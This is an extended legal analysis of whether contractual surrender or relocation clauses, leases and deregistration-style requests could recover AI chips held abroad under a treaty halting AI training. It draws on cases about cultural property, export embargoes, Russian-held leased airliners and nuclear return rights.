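In about 1972 a man found a valuable Maori carving, five wooden panels from the front of a food store, in a New Zealand swamp. A dealer bought it, exported it without the required permission, and sold it to the collector George Ortiz for $65,000, according to the House of Lords' *Attorney General of New Zealand v Ortiz* (1983). In 1978 Ortiz sent it to Sotheby's in London to help pay a ransom for his kidnapped daughter. When New Zealand sued, Sotheby's agreed to hold the carving, and the rest of Ortiz's collection raised enough for the ransom, according to vLex's *Attorney General of New Zealand v Ortiz*.

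New Zealand law provided that an unlawfully exported historic article "shall be forfeited". The government argued that this wording had made it the owner as soon as the carving left the country. The House of Lords held that ownership would pass only when officials seized the carving. Because they had never done so, New Zealand had no title to assert in London.

In *Attorney-General of New Zealand v Ortiz*, the Court of Appeal thought New Zealand would lose even if title had passed at export, because Lord Denning considered the forfeiture rule a public law and the other two judges considered it penal. A passage in that decision contrasts confiscation with acquiring an article "in exchange for proper compensation". The House of Lords expressly left open whether these views were right. Still, the contrast suggests that a foreign court would be less likely to see surrender as a punishment if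 the clause promised payment.

The United States had lost a similar case in England in 1971. It claimed goods on an American-registered ship because the senders allegedly owed tax. It relied only on a notice of levy, which supposedly gave it title. Denning thought the claim might have succeeded if officials had first taken the goods into a warehouse in Baltimore. A notice claiming title to servers already in Malaysia would have the same weakness.

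Iran had more success claiming eighteen carved jars, bowls and cups, between 4,000 and 5,000 years old, held by Barakat, a London gallery. Iran said they came from recent illegal digs in its Jiroft region. A 1979 Iranian law required finders to hand over antiquities but did not plainly state that Iran owned them, and the trial judge ruled against Iran.

The Court of Appeal reversed this. The law gave Iran essentially all the normal rights of an owner and left the finder with none. Iran was therefore claiming its own property, as a private owner might, and could sue even though it had never possessed the objects. The University of Geneva's *Jiroft Collection* notes that the ruling settled only that Iran could bring the claim. Barakat still disputed where the objects came from.

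Iran and New Zealand claimed to have become owners in different ways. A state that confiscates private property can recover it in England only if it took possession first. Iran had not taken the jars from an earlier owner, because its law applied to antiquities that nobody had yet found.

This resembles the argument in the bump-stock litigation that an existing law can limit title to things made later. But a new chip belongs first to its manufacturer and then to a series of buyers. If American law transferred the firm's title to the government during a halt, an English or Malaysian court would probably treat the transfer as confiscation.

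### Keeping title before the chips leave

The American company would have a better claim if it leased the servers to the Malaysian firm instead of selling them, because it would own them before they left the United States and keep title throughout. When the lease ended, it could ask a Malaysian court to order the return of its property without asking the court to enforce any export rule.

The timing of a transfer of ownership matters because courts generally apply the law of the place where the object was at that moment. If the clause transfers title to the United States on the day a treaty takes effect, the servers would already be in Malaysia, so courts would apply Malaysian law to decide whether the transfer was valid. Drafters should therefore settle ownership before export.

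Even an owner with good title can lose it. If the firm sold two leased servers in a country that protects honest purchasers, the buyer might become their owner. Barakat similarly argued that its purchases in France, Germany and Switzerland had given it good title to the jars.

A court may also ask whom the lessor is really acting for. In the 1930s a Spanish bank claimed securities that the exiled King of Spain held in London. The Spanish Republic had declared him an outlaw and seized his property, and the English court found that the bank was in substance asserting the Republic's rights. An American lessor that recalled its servers only because BIS told it to could face the same objection.

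To reduce this risk, the lease could let the lessor recall the servers on 30 days' notice for any reason. The American government could then put pressure on the lessor at home, and the Malaysian court would see an ordinary commercial recall. The firm would presumably want a much lower rent, since it could lose its servers at any time.

A contractual right to collect servers is less reliable than title. In a 1955 English case, a supplier named Jarvis agreed to take back bathroom fittings from a customer who had not paid for them, but a third person was holding the fittings and would not let him collect them. Jarvis lost because the fittings already belonged to the customer. In 2007 the Court of Appeal doubted that the case created a general rule, so a supplier might have a better chance today against a neighbour holding the firm's servers.

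An international agreement could help even a claimant with no title. The court said it would have allowed Iran's claim even if the claim had involved a public law, because countries widely accept that they should help one another recover stolen antiquities. Britain and Iran had both joined a UNESCO convention on the subject. A Malaysian judge could reason similarly about chips if Malaysia had joined a treaty to halt AI development.

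Relying on a judge's sympathy would be unwise, though. After losing the carving, New Zealand proposed a Commonwealth scheme under which countries would recognise one another's export bans, but the proposal led to no concrete action. An AI treaty should require each member to put the relocation duty into its own law, so that Malaysian officials could enforce a Malaysian rule.

### The dispute over the Soviet pipeline

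The United States has tried before to use private promises to extend its export rules. In December 1981, after Poland's government imposed martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. The ban left a gap because European manufacturers had already received some American rotors for the pipeline's turbines, and a French company had a licence to make more (Perlow, 1983, *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*).

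In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology. It applied even if they had signed their Soviet contracts before the first ban.

Consent was one of the grounds for the new rules. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) lists three situations in which the rules covered foreign products made with American technology:

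- The export rules had required a written assurance when the technology left the United States.
- A person under American jurisdiction was receiving royalties for it or had licensed its use.
- The foreign recipient had agreed, in a licence or other contract, to follow American export controls.

The European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, argued that goods and technology have no nationality. They cited courts in Hong Kong and Antwerp that had refused to recognize American jurisdiction over American goods once they were unloaded abroad. They also condemned the use of promises in private contracts to extend that jurisdiction. In their view, a government that systematically encourages such promises misuses freedom of contract to get around the limits that international law places on its power.

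The Communities added that a company cannot stop its home state from objecting. This is a serious problem for a surrender clause, because Malaysia keeps its authority over what happens in a Malaysian building even if the Malaysian firm signs away its own rights.

A buyer who signed a surrender clause before delivery would at least have less reason to complain about retroactive rules. Perlow explains that earlier controls relied on written assurances given in advance, while the June rules applied to companies that had received no warning.

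The reason for a halt might also be more persuasive than the reason for the pipeline ban. The European Communities pointed out that the United States had based that ban on its foreign-policy powers rather than on national security. Some lawyers accept that a state may prohibit foreign conduct that threatens its security if countries with developed legal systems generally treat that conduct as a crime. The United States could use this argument for AI chips only after many other countries had banned the same training runs.

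European companies had to choose which government to obey. France formally ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to deliver compressors for the pipeline. French police supervised the loading on August 26, and that afternoon the US Commerce Department cut the subsidiary off from American exports. Governments settled the dispute by negotiation. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November and announced an agreement on trade with the Soviet bloc, but France said three hours later that it was not a party to it.

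A Dutch court had meanwhile dealt with the embargo directly. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground. The contract named the Soviet Union as the destination. Sensor refused to deliver because it thought an American-owned company had to respect the embargo, according to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V.*

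On September 17, 1982, the District Court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver. The law report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), lists the grounds for American jurisdiction that the court considered, including nationality, the protection of national interests, and effects inside the United States. The court found that none of them justified applying the embargo to Sensor.

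Sensor relied on its American ownership rather than on a promise to obey American law, so the decision leaves open how a Dutch court would treat a signed surrender clause. It does show what could happen if the chip holder had also made promises to someone else. If the Malaysian firm had rented its servers to a local hospital for three years, the hospital could ask a court to order the firm to keep them running, and the firm could not assume that an American licence condition would excuse it from the rental agreement.

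### Sending the dispute to arbitrators

The supplier and the firm could agree to use private arbitrators instead of a court. The arbitrators could order the firm to return the servers or pay damages. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries, including Malaysia, must generally enforce arbitration awards made in other countries without retrying the dispute.

A court may still refuse to enforce an award if doing so would violate its own country's public policy. Judges usually interpret this exception narrowly. In one American case, a company had abandoned a paper mill project in Egypt in 1967, when Egypt broke off relations with the United States. The company argued that American foreign policy should excuse it from paying its Egyptian client. A federal appeals court enforced the award in 1974, reserving the exception for violations of the most basic ideas of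 morality and justice.

A lessor with an award for the return of its own servers would therefore have a good chance of enforcing it. If the award instead ordered the firm to hand servers to the American government because a treaty had taken effect, enforcement would be less likely, since a court could treat the award as an attempt to enforce foreign public law. Some countries, including the United States, also apply the convention only to commercial disputes, and a dispute over a duty to help carry out a halt might not count as commercial.

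Arbitrators cannot normally bind somebody who never agreed to arbitration, such as a neighbour who bought two of the servers. They may also be too slow, because a full case can easily take more than a year and the MIRI treaty allows 120 days for gathering chips. But many arbitration bodies can appoint an emergency arbitrator within days, who could at least order the firm not to sell or move the servers while the case continued.

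### When the buyer is a government

If a Malaysian ministry bought the servers, a claimant suing outside Malaysia would also have to deal with state immunity, which limits the power of one country's courts to judge another country or seize its property. Most countries make an exception for commercial dealings, and an ordinary purchase of servers would normally fall within it.

A claimant could win the case and still be unable to collect anything. State property has separate protection from seizure, which is strongest for military equipment and other property that serves a public function. A surrender clause should therefore contain two express waivers, one for the lawsuit and one for seizing the chips.

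Even a broad waiver of immunity can fail. Argentina had waived immunity in bonds it later stopped paying, and in October 2012 a court in Ghana detained an Argentine navy training ship at a bondholder's request. That December, an international tribunal ordered Ghana to release the ship because international law gives warships immunity. A government that wanted to keep its chips could move them to a defence agency and argue that they are immune too. A state university or state-owned cloud company would usually have a weaker claim to immunity.

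Immunity would not protect the ministry in Malaysia's own courts, but the claimant would be asking Malaysian judges to take computers from their own government because of an American licence. Officials would be better off getting Malaysia's agreement through diplomacy before the sale.

### Laws that forbid a company to comply

Some governments make it illegal for their companies to obey certain foreign rules. The EU's 1996 blocking regulation forbids European companies to comply with the American laws on its list, gives no effect to foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies recover their losses. Kneppelhout's *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021) explains that the EU extended the list after President Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement and restored American sanctions.

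The listed laws mainly concern Cuba and Iran. They do not include the general export rules that BIS uses for AI chips, so the regulation would not stop a Dutch company from honouring a surrender clause. The EU could add those rules if it objected strongly enough.

Even when a law is listed, the outcome depends on the facts of the case. The EU's Court of Justice gave its first judgment on the regulation in *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland GmbH*, a case about a German telecoms company that had cancelled an Iranian bank's contracts. The court held that the ban applied even though no American authority had ordered the company to cancel. But before reinstating such a contract, a national court must consider whether the company's resulting losses would be disproportionate.

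China's laws are more flexible because they do not depend on a fixed list. Under Commerce Ministry rules from January 2021, Chinese companies must report foreign measures that improperly restrict their normal business with third countries, and the ministry can then order companies not to comply. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed in June 2021, forbids organisations and individuals to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organisations. Those harmed can sue in Chinese courts. The government issued detailed regulations under this law in March 2025.

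In May 2025, after BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's Commerce Ministry said that anyone who carried out or assisted the American measures could be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

If a Chinese company owned the Malaysian firm, obeying a surrender clause could therefore expose the parent to legal action in China. An American lessor with offices or customers in China might also hesitate to recall its servers. This conflict would largely disappear if China joined the halt, as the MIRI treaty assumes, and would be worst if the United States triggered the clause alone.

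### Where the holder could seek compensation

If Malaysia joined the halt and its own officials collected the servers, nobody would need a foreign court order. The Malaysian firm would have an obvious claim against its own government, because the country's constitution forbids laws that provide for the compulsory acquisition or use of property without adequate compensation.

The firm would find it much harder to sue the United States in Malaysia. Writing export rules and deciding when a treaty takes effect are acts of government, so they fall outside the usual commercial exception to state immunity. The firm could sue its American supplier instead if, for example, the supplier cancelled a maintenance contract because of the clause.

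Collecting the money might then be difficult. LexBlog describes a US bill that would stop private parties from enforcing some foreign judgments and arbitral awards in American courts. It would cover disputes in which a company failed to perform a contract because it was complying with US sanctions. It would also apply if the foreign court based its jurisdiction on American sanctions or export controls, or on a blocking law. The bill responds to Russian judgments against American companies that left Russia after 2022, but its wording could affect a dispute over chips.

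### Notice under the European Convention

If the firm were in Sweden and Swedish officials took its servers, it could eventually bring a claim to the European Court of Human Rights. The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 states, but not the United States or Malaysia. Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the Convention protects the possessions of companies as well as individuals.

The article allows a state to take property in the public interest, under conditions set out in law, and to control how owners use it. Either way, the Court asks whether the state has struck a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights, and it considers compensation as part of that balance.

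*Fredin v. Sweden* (1991) shows how prior warning affects the outcome of a case. The Fredins owned a gravel pit with a permit from 1963. In 1973 Sweden changed its law so that officials could revoke permits more than ten years old without compensation. The Fredins made their main investments after this change. In 1984 officials ordered them to stop digging within three years, and later gave them another eleven months.

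The Court found no violation of the Fredins' property rights. They still owned the land, so the Court treated the order as a control on use. It accepted that they had suffered substantial losses, but held that after the 1973 change they could not legitimately expect to keep digging for a long time.

This reasoning would support an order to relocate servers, since the owner keeps title and has had clear warning. However, the Fredins had almost four years to close their business. An owner with 120 days to move its servers could argue that the deadline was unfair, even if the duty to move them was fair.

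Notice helps the state less when the state takes the property itself. In *James v. United Kingdom* (1986), the Court said that taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value would normally be disproportionate, but that an important public purpose may justify paying less than full market value. Sweden could therefore make a reasonable case for paying the scheduled $1.2 million for servers worth $1.6 million, but would have much more trouble defending a clause that paid nothing.

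One case does support the loss of property without payment under a long-standing rule. J.A. Pye, an English property company, lost 23 hectares to neighbours who had occupied the land for 12 years. The rule was in force long before Pye acquired the land, and in 2007 the Court found, by ten votes to seven, that there was no violation. But Pye could have kept its land by asserting its rights in time, whereas a chip owner can do nothing to stop a treaty from taking effect.

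### Notice under investment treaties

Many countries have treaties that let foreign investors bring claims against them before international arbitrators. If the Malaysian firm had a foreign parent company whose home country had such a treaty with Malaysia, the parent might be able to claim against Malaysia for the loss of the servers. An investment treaty would be hard to use against the United States, because servers in Malaysia are not an investment on American territory.

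These treaties generally require compensation for expropriation, which includes outright seizure and regulation so severe that it has much the same effect. Tribunals have been reluctant to treat ordinary health and environmental rules as expropriation.

Methanex, a Canadian company, made methanol, an ingredient of a petrol additive called MTBE. California banned MTBE because it was contaminating drinking water, and Methanex claimed about $970 million under the North American Free Trade Agreement. The tribunal rejected the claim in *Methanex v. United States* (2005), reasoning that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not normally an expropriation unless the government specifically promised the investor that it would not regulate. Methanex had also entered a market where everyone knew that officials kept restricting chemicals.

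The tribunal in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016) took a similar view of tobacco rules. Uruguay had required health warnings covering 80% of the front and back of cigarette packets and allowed only one version of each brand. The tribunal held that, given worldwide concern about smoking, a cigarette maker could only have expected regulation to become stricter. It also found that the rules were not an expropriation, because the company's business in Uruguay had kept enough of its value.

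A government that ordered relocation could rely on both decisions. It might not need a surrender clause, because the tribunals accepted general public concern as a warning. A signed clause would be a clearer warning and would make it difficult for the owner to claim that officials had promised never to restrict the chips. But neither Methanex nor Philip Morris had to hand over its equipment, so the decisions offer less support to a government that takes servers.

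Some treaties have an exception for essential security interests. When India cancelled a company's right to use satellite spectrum, a tribunal found in 2016 that the exception covered the roughly 60% of the spectrum that India wanted for military purposes, and that India was liable for the rest. As under American law, a government would therefore be in a weaker position if it used the surrendered chips itself.

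| Legal system | Relocation after clear notice | Surrender without payment after clear notice |
|---|---|---|
| **US Constitution** | The government probably owes nothing for the servers. | Uncertain. *McCutchen* could defeat the claim, but *Horne* favours the owner. |
| **European Convention** | The state has a good defence if the deadline is fair. | The state normally has to pay, though perhaps less than market value. |
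| **Investment treaties** | The owner has a weak claim unless the state promised not to regulate. | The state normally has to pay unless a security exception applies. |

The main difference is the limited-title argument, which could defeat an American claim altogether. In *McCutchen*, both the limit on title and the order to give up the bump stocks came from American law. The Malaysian firm's title depends on Malaysian law, so Malaysia could not easily argue that a condition written by BIS had limited that title. To use the argument, Malaysia would have to put the surrender duty into its own law before the servers arrived, for example as an import condition.

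## What happened when equipment had to come back from another country?

Nobody has yet recalled AI chips from abroad, but owners and governments have tried to recover aircraft, nuclear supplies and weapons under terms agreed in advance. They mostly succeeded when the host government let the equipment leave. Holding title helped, but it did not get Western companies' airliners out of Russia.

### A request the airline signs before it defaults

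An airliner needs to be on a national register to fly internationally, and it cannot validly be on two registers at once. A leasing company that takes an aircraft back from one airline and wants to lease it in another country must therefore get the first country to remove it from the register and allow its export. In the past, an airline that had stopped paying could delay this by withholding its consent.

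The Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its Aircraft Protocol, which deal with rights in expensive mobile equipment, let the lessor obtain that consent at the start. The airline signs an irrevocable deregistration and export request, which it cannot withdraw without the lessor's written agreement. The form, reproduced in acts.co.za's *Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment Act, 2007* (2007), is addressed to the aviation registry and gives the aircraft's serial number.

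If the airline defaults, the lessor presents the request and certifies that anyone with a higher-ranking registered claim has been paid or has agreed. The registry must then honour the request, subject to safety laws (*University of Oslo's Protocol to the Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment*).

This is probably the best existing model for enforcing a surrender clause abroad. The holder consents before any dispute, the form identifies a particular machine, and the lessor can take the form to an official instead of suing. But removing a server from a register would not stop it from working, whereas an airliner removed from its register cannot lawfully fly abroad.

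### Russia keeps the airliners

When Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, its airlines were leasing several hundred aircraft from Western companies. The European Union banned such leases and gave the lessors until March 28 to end existing ones. *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), the judgment in a later insurance trial in London, describes what happened next almost day by day.

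On February 26 the Irish lessor AerCap asked its Russian customers to fly its aircraft to France, Spain or Ireland. A few airlines did send leased aircraft abroad. Between March 3 and 8, planes leased to Royal Flight, Nordwind and Azur left Russia for Turkey, Egypt and Mexico, where the lessors eventually recovered them. All three were private charter airlines with strong Turkish connections. They may have had more to lose abroad than Aeroflot, which was majority-owned by the Russian state.

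The Russian government soon stopped other airlines from doing the same. On February 27 the Prosecutor General warned that helping foreign organisations against Russia's security could be treason. Aviation officials told airlines to apply for Russian registration of their foreign aircraft, and advised them to stop flying abroad in case other countries seized the planes. A ban on exporting aircraft took effect on March 10, two weeks after the invasion. Later that month, the government let airlines register leased aircraft in Russia without the lessor's consent or proof that the aircraft had been removed from their old register.

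A deregistration request could do little about this, because neither the country of registration nor ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, could remove a plane from a Russian airport. Most of the planes were registered in Bermuda, which sided with the owners. It suspended the airworthiness certificates of aircraft operating in Russia and refused a Russian request to deregister about 450 planes because only their owners could ask for that, according to AVweb's *ICAO Tells Russia To Stop Registering Foreign-Owned Airliners*. ICAO asked Russia for evidence that the planes had left their old registers, received none, and identified an immediate safety risk.

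Foreign-made aircraft carried about 95% of Russia's airline passengers. The transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told a parliamentary committee that "giving them up means leaving ourselves without aviation". The airline S7 did return two Boeing 737 MAX 8s, which Russia had already grounded, but the return took eight months.

Whether a lessor could recover a plane outside Russia depended on where it was. AerCap kept one in Turkey and recovered another that was undergoing maintenance in Taiwan, but two left the Dominican Republic despite its attempts to hold them. Savelyev later said that lessors had demanded 595 planes and that Russia had lost 75. A lessor of AI servers would have fewer such chances, because servers do not regularly travel to countries where somebody could seize them.

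Refusing to return the planes hurt Russia. By 2025 it was asking ICAO's members for relief from sanctions on spare parts and complaining that 37 countries had closed their airspace to its airlines, according to The Moscow Times (2025). But by Savelyev's figures, the airlines carried 95 million people in 2022, down from 111 million the year before. Returning the planes would probably have reduced passenger numbers far more.

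### The lessors recover money instead

*Seized but Not Lost*, an analysis by the credit-rating agency KBRA, values the aircraft that Russia kept at about $10 billion. Lessors have recovered part of this from Russian sources. In 2023 AerCap received $1.3 billion in settlements with Russian airlines and an insurer, and another lessor, DAE, received $119 million for the aircraft it had leased to Aeroflot.

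The lessors also sued their own insurers in London over 147 aircraft and 16 engines, insured for more than $4.5 billion. The insurers disagreed about whether the airlines had chosen to keep the planes or the Russian government had made them, because different policies covered the two situations. In June 2025 the court held that the lessors had lost the planes on March 10, 2022, when the export ban took effect, and that the insurers covering war risks had to pay (*Judiciary of England and Wales' Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims (2025)*).

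AerCap's award was about $1 billion. *AerCap reports full year 2025 results* (Aviation News Online) puts the company's total recoveries since 2023 at around $3 billion, more than the $2.7 billion net charge it recorded in 2022 (*AerCap's $1 billion award in insurance case*, Law Society Gazette).

The insurers may still get some of their money back. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed them to appeal on every ground they had raised, including whether the lessors had lost the planes (*Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's Russian Aircraft Policy Claims (2026)*). Another trial, about insurance the airlines had arranged, was due to begin in October 2026, according to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*.

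Insurance against failing to recover leased property existed before the war, and some of the insurers in the London case argued that AerCap should have bought it. They estimated that a year's cover with a $100 million limit would have cost $900,000, compared with $1,868 for the war-risks part of the cover AerCap relied on. At that estimated rate of 0.9% of the limit, insuring $1.6 million of leased servers would cost $14,400 a year, though insurers have had good reason to charge more since 2022.

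Most of the aircraft in the London case were still in Russia and carrying passengers in June 2025, according to 4 Pump Court (2025), a group of London barristers. A leasing company can accept money instead of a plane, but money would not help officials trying to halt AI training, because the holder could still use the chips.

### A year's delay in India

In May 2023 the Indian airline Go First entered insolvency proceedings with 54 leased aircraft. India had joined the Cape Town Convention in 2008, and the lessors held signed requests ready to use. But Indian insolvency law imposed a moratorium, a temporary ban on creditors taking property from the company, and the aviation regulator did not process the requests while it lasted.

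The planes sat on the ground for about a year, and at least one lessor complained to the court that parts were missing from its aircraft. In October 2023 the government exempted aircraft from the moratorium. The Delhi High Court applied the exemption retrospectively in April 2024 and ordered the regulator to deregister all 54 planes within five working days (Morgan Lewis, *Indian Aviation and Cape Town Part II*, 2025).

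The government did not oppose the convention, but India had no law giving the convention priority over the insolvency rules until Parliament passed the Protection of Interests in Aircraft Objects Act, which came into force on May 1, 2025. The Act overrides conflicting domestic law, according to Insolvency Tracker's *New aircraft law gives legislative backing to Cape Town Convention* (2025), but section 7 makes deregistration requests subject to India's general aviation law (Indian Kanoon, *Section 7 in The Protection of Interests in Aircraft Objects Act, 2025*, 2025). In September 2025 the government published draft rules with detailed procedures and forms (*Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' Annual India Aviation Roundup 2025*).

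Insolvency could be a bigger problem for chips than it was for aircraft. A halt that sharply lowered chip prices could bankrupt many companies that hold them, just as officials began collecting the chips. The MIRI treaty allows 120 days to gather chips, while Go First's lessors waited almost a year for a court order. Countries that joined a halt would therefore need to exempt surrender and relocation from their insolvency moratoriums beforehand.

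### Rights to take back nuclear supplies

The United States exports reactors and nuclear fuel under agreements named after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Since 1978 the Act has required these agreements to let the United States demand its exports back if the other country explodes a nuclear device, or if it ends or breaks an agreement for international inspections (safeguards). There are exceptions, mainly for countries that already had nuclear weapons. The right covers material and equipment from the United States and any plutonium that the buyer produced with them.

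A country that takes equipment back may have to pay for it. In its 2007 agreement with India, the United States promised to pay fair market value and the costs of removal before taking anything away. India consented in advance to any return, but the price would be worked out at the time of the return.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar power under Article XII of its statute. If a country breaks the terms of an Agency project and does not correct this within a reasonable time, the Agency may withdraw the materials and equipment that it or a member state supplied. Most nuclear trade is directly between countries, outside such projects, so the power covers relatively little of it.

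Neither right appears ever to have been formally used to take back nuclear supplies. The IAEA has found Iraq, North Korea, Iran and other countries in breach of their safeguards obligations, but has not recalled equipment from them under Article XII. Inspectors did remove highly enriched uranium from Iraq in the early 1990s, some of it supplied by France and the Soviet Union, but they relied on a United Nations Security Council resolution that Iraq accepted after losing the Gulf War.

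### The reactors at Tarapur

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, before American law required the modern right of return. In 1963, the United States had agreed to supply 30 years of fuel for two American-built power reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. The plutonium for the test came from a different reactor, which Canada had supplied and which used American heavy water. India also said the explosion was peaceful and so broke none of its promises.

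The United States did not recover the reactors or their fuel, and it continued some fuel shipments. In 1978 Congress made most future exports conditional on inspections of all a country's nuclear facilities, and India refused those inspections. President Carter approved another shipment anyway in 1980, and the Senate allowed it by two votes.

American officials had a practical reason to keep supplying fuel to the Tarapur plant. India argued that if the United States stopped, India would no longer have to follow the agreement's restrictions on the fuel it had already received. In 1982 the two governments settled on France as a replacement supplier, with inspections continuing at the plant. China and Russia later supplied fuel too, and the spent American fuel stayed in India.

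A buyer could make a similar argument against a surrender clause. Suppose the American company had promised the Malaysian firm five years of repairs and software updates, then stopped providing them when the firm refused to surrender its servers. The firm could claim that the loss of support released it from the rest of the contract. The surrender clause should state that the duty to give up the chips and any limits on their use continue even if the supplier withdraws its support.

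Taiwan came closer to returning nuclear supplies on demand. In 1988 a Taiwanese nuclear scientist told the United States about secret weapons-related work, and American officials pressed Taiwan to close a research reactor. Taiwan shut it down and let them take away its heavy water. The pressure was diplomatic, and Taiwan had strong reasons to agree because it depended on the United States for weapons and for the nuclear fuel its power stations used.

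Countries have been much more willing to return nuclear material that they no longer wanted. Since 1996 the United States has taken back American-origin spent fuel from research reactors in many countries, and has paid for its removal from the poorer ones. Reactor operators were glad to be rid of radioactive waste. Owners of working AI chips would not be glad to give them up, though owners of broken or very old chips might be.

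### Leased warships and captured weapons

A government that buys American weapons normally owns them, but the Arms Export Control Act requires it to promise to get American consent before transferring them or using them for unapproved purposes. Allies generally keep this promise even long after delivery. In 2023 Denmark and the Netherlands got American permission before giving Ukraine F-16 fighters they had owned for decades.

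The United States has a stronger right to take back equipment it has given away or leased. Countries that receive weapons as grants must offer them back once they no longer need them for the agreed purpose. Leases normally last no more than five years, and the President can end one at any time and demand the equipment back immediately. The United States still owns leased equipment, so it does not need to show that the other country broke a promise.

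Pakistan complied with such terms in the 1990s. It had leased eight American frigates in 1988 and 1989. In 1990 the United States cut off most military aid because of Pakistan's nuclear programme, then declined to renew the leases. Pakistan returned the frigates in 1993 and 1994 despite poor relations with the United States.

Pakistan probably lost less by returning these ships than Russia would have by returning its airliners. The ships were about 25 years old and expensive to run without American parts. Pakistan had also paid for F-16s that the United States was refusing to deliver, so it had good reason to avoid another dispute over American military property.

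The Taliban refused a similar demand from President Trump in early 2025. He wanted them to return equipment that the United States had given to the previous Afghan government's forces, much of which the Taliban had captured when they took control of the country in 2021. The US Defense Department estimated that equipment worth about $7 billion remained in Afghanistan.

The Taliban had never agreed to any return terms, and the United States had transferred ownership of most of the equipment. The Taliban also had little to gain by cooperating, since they were already under sanctions and most countries did not recognise their government. Helicopters soon become unusable without trained mechanics and spare parts, but rifles and trucks can last for years.

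Even complicated weapons can keep working after their supplier stops supporting them. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution. The United States then stopped supplying parts, but Iran flew the planes throughout its war with Iraq in the 1980s. It kept some in service for decades by repairing them locally, taking parts from other aircraft and buying on the black market.

### What made holders give equipment back

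The table compares the cases on four conditions that seem to have affected the result.

| Case | Who held title? | Did the host government cooperate? | What did the holder risk by refusing? | Was it useful without the supplier? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Airliners in Russia** | Foreign lessors | No | Spare parts and foreign routes, much of which sanctions had already cut off | Yes, with difficulty | Russia kept most of them. |
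| **Go First in India** | Lessors | Eventually | Little, because the airline had already failed | Not to a grounded airline | The court ordered deregistration after a year. |
| **Tarapur in India** | India held the reactors | Not on return | American fuel | Yes, with French fuel | They stayed in India. |
| **Taiwan's research reactor** | Taiwan held the reactor | Yes | American weapons and reactor fuel | For a time | Taiwan closed it and gave up the heavy water. |
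| **Frigates in Pakistan** | United States | Yes | A worse dispute over its F-16s | For a time, at high cost | Pakistan returned them. |
| **Weapons in Afghanistan** | Mostly the former Afghan government | No | Little | Partly | The Taliban kept them. |

In these cases, the host government's cooperation was a better guide to whether equipment was returned than legal title was. Russia kept aircraft that belonged to foreign companies, and Taiwan gave up material from a reactor it owned. But when the government itself holds the equipment, saying that it cooperated mostly just means that it returned the equipment, so it is more useful to ask why it did.

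Taiwan and Pakistan both still wanted something from the United States. Russia had already lost much of what lessors and Western governments could withhold, and returning the planes would not have ended the sanctions imposed for invading Ukraine. A threat works badly if the government making it has already carried it out, or if the country holding the equipment expects the same penalty even if it complies.

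These are only six cases, and they differ in many other ways. They also make returns look harder than they usually are, because disputes attract attention. Lessors routinely recover aircraft from airlines that stop paying, and military leases end without anyone outside the two governments noticing.

### The same 64 chips in three countries

AI chips would not meet the last condition well. A server needs electricity and cooling but no fuel from its supplier, and it can run for years with occasional repairs. Without the supplier's support, many chips would eventually fail, but in about six months the 64 chips could reach the level of training that the MIRI treaty prohibits. Unless the supplier could disable the chips remotely, the holder would have plenty of time to use them.

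Suppose the American company leases its eight servers to a firm in the Netherlands, an ally whose government has joined the halt. The company keeps title, the Dutch government wants the chips secured, and the firm could lose future supplies if it refused to give them up. The servers would still work without the company's help, but the firm could not easily use them openly. Relocation would probably succeed, and Dutch officials could order it even if the firm owned the chips. The main risk is a delay like the one in India, especially if the firm became insolvent.

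An ally outside the agreement would be harder to predict. The Netherlands, for example, might respect the lessor's title but still object to the United States deciding when a Dutch company must give up its computers. Denmark and the Netherlands asked permission to pass on F-16s, which shows that allies will ask before transferring equipment, but that is a much smaller concession than giving it up.

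If the Malaysian firm had the servers and Malaysia had not joined the halt, only the lease would clearly favour the American company, because Malaysian courts would be more willing to return its property than to enforce an American halt. The firm could delay while still earning rent from the servers, and the government would have no treaty duty to act quickly.

Malaysia could make the servers' return far more likely by agreeing before the sale to accept a standard form like the airline's deregistration request. The firm would sign the form when the servers arrived, and a named Malaysian agency would have to act on it within a fixed number of days. Malaysia might agree to this in exchange for easier access to chips, particularly if the servers could move to a monitored site inside the country.

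If the chips are in a rival country that hasn't joined the halt, the Russian case is the best guide, and it suggests that neither a lease nor a signed request would get them back. The rival's government could want the chips more than ever because its competitors would have stopped training, and it could forbid their export or order the holder to keep them running. Giving 120 days' notice would make this easy, since Russia banned aircraft exports only 14 days after invading Ukraine.

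If the rival had joined the halt, its own officials would collect the chips, so American return terms would hardly matter. Inspectors would still have to check that no chips were missing.

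## What could make an overseas owner comply without a court?

The lessors had no way to switch off the airliners that Russia kept, but a chip supplier could have more control. If the Malaysian firm refuses to move its eight servers and no local court will help, the supplier or the American government could try to locate or disable the servers, or could refuse to sell the firm anything else.

As of 2026, the technology to locate chips exists, and governments have long experience of cutting companies off from supplies. However, no AI chip on sale appears to need a government's continuing approval to run.

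### Measuring distance with response times

A server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message, because the chip cannot reply before the message reaches it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method using a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark server" at a known address sends the chip a signal and times how long the chip takes to reply with cryptographic proof of its identity.

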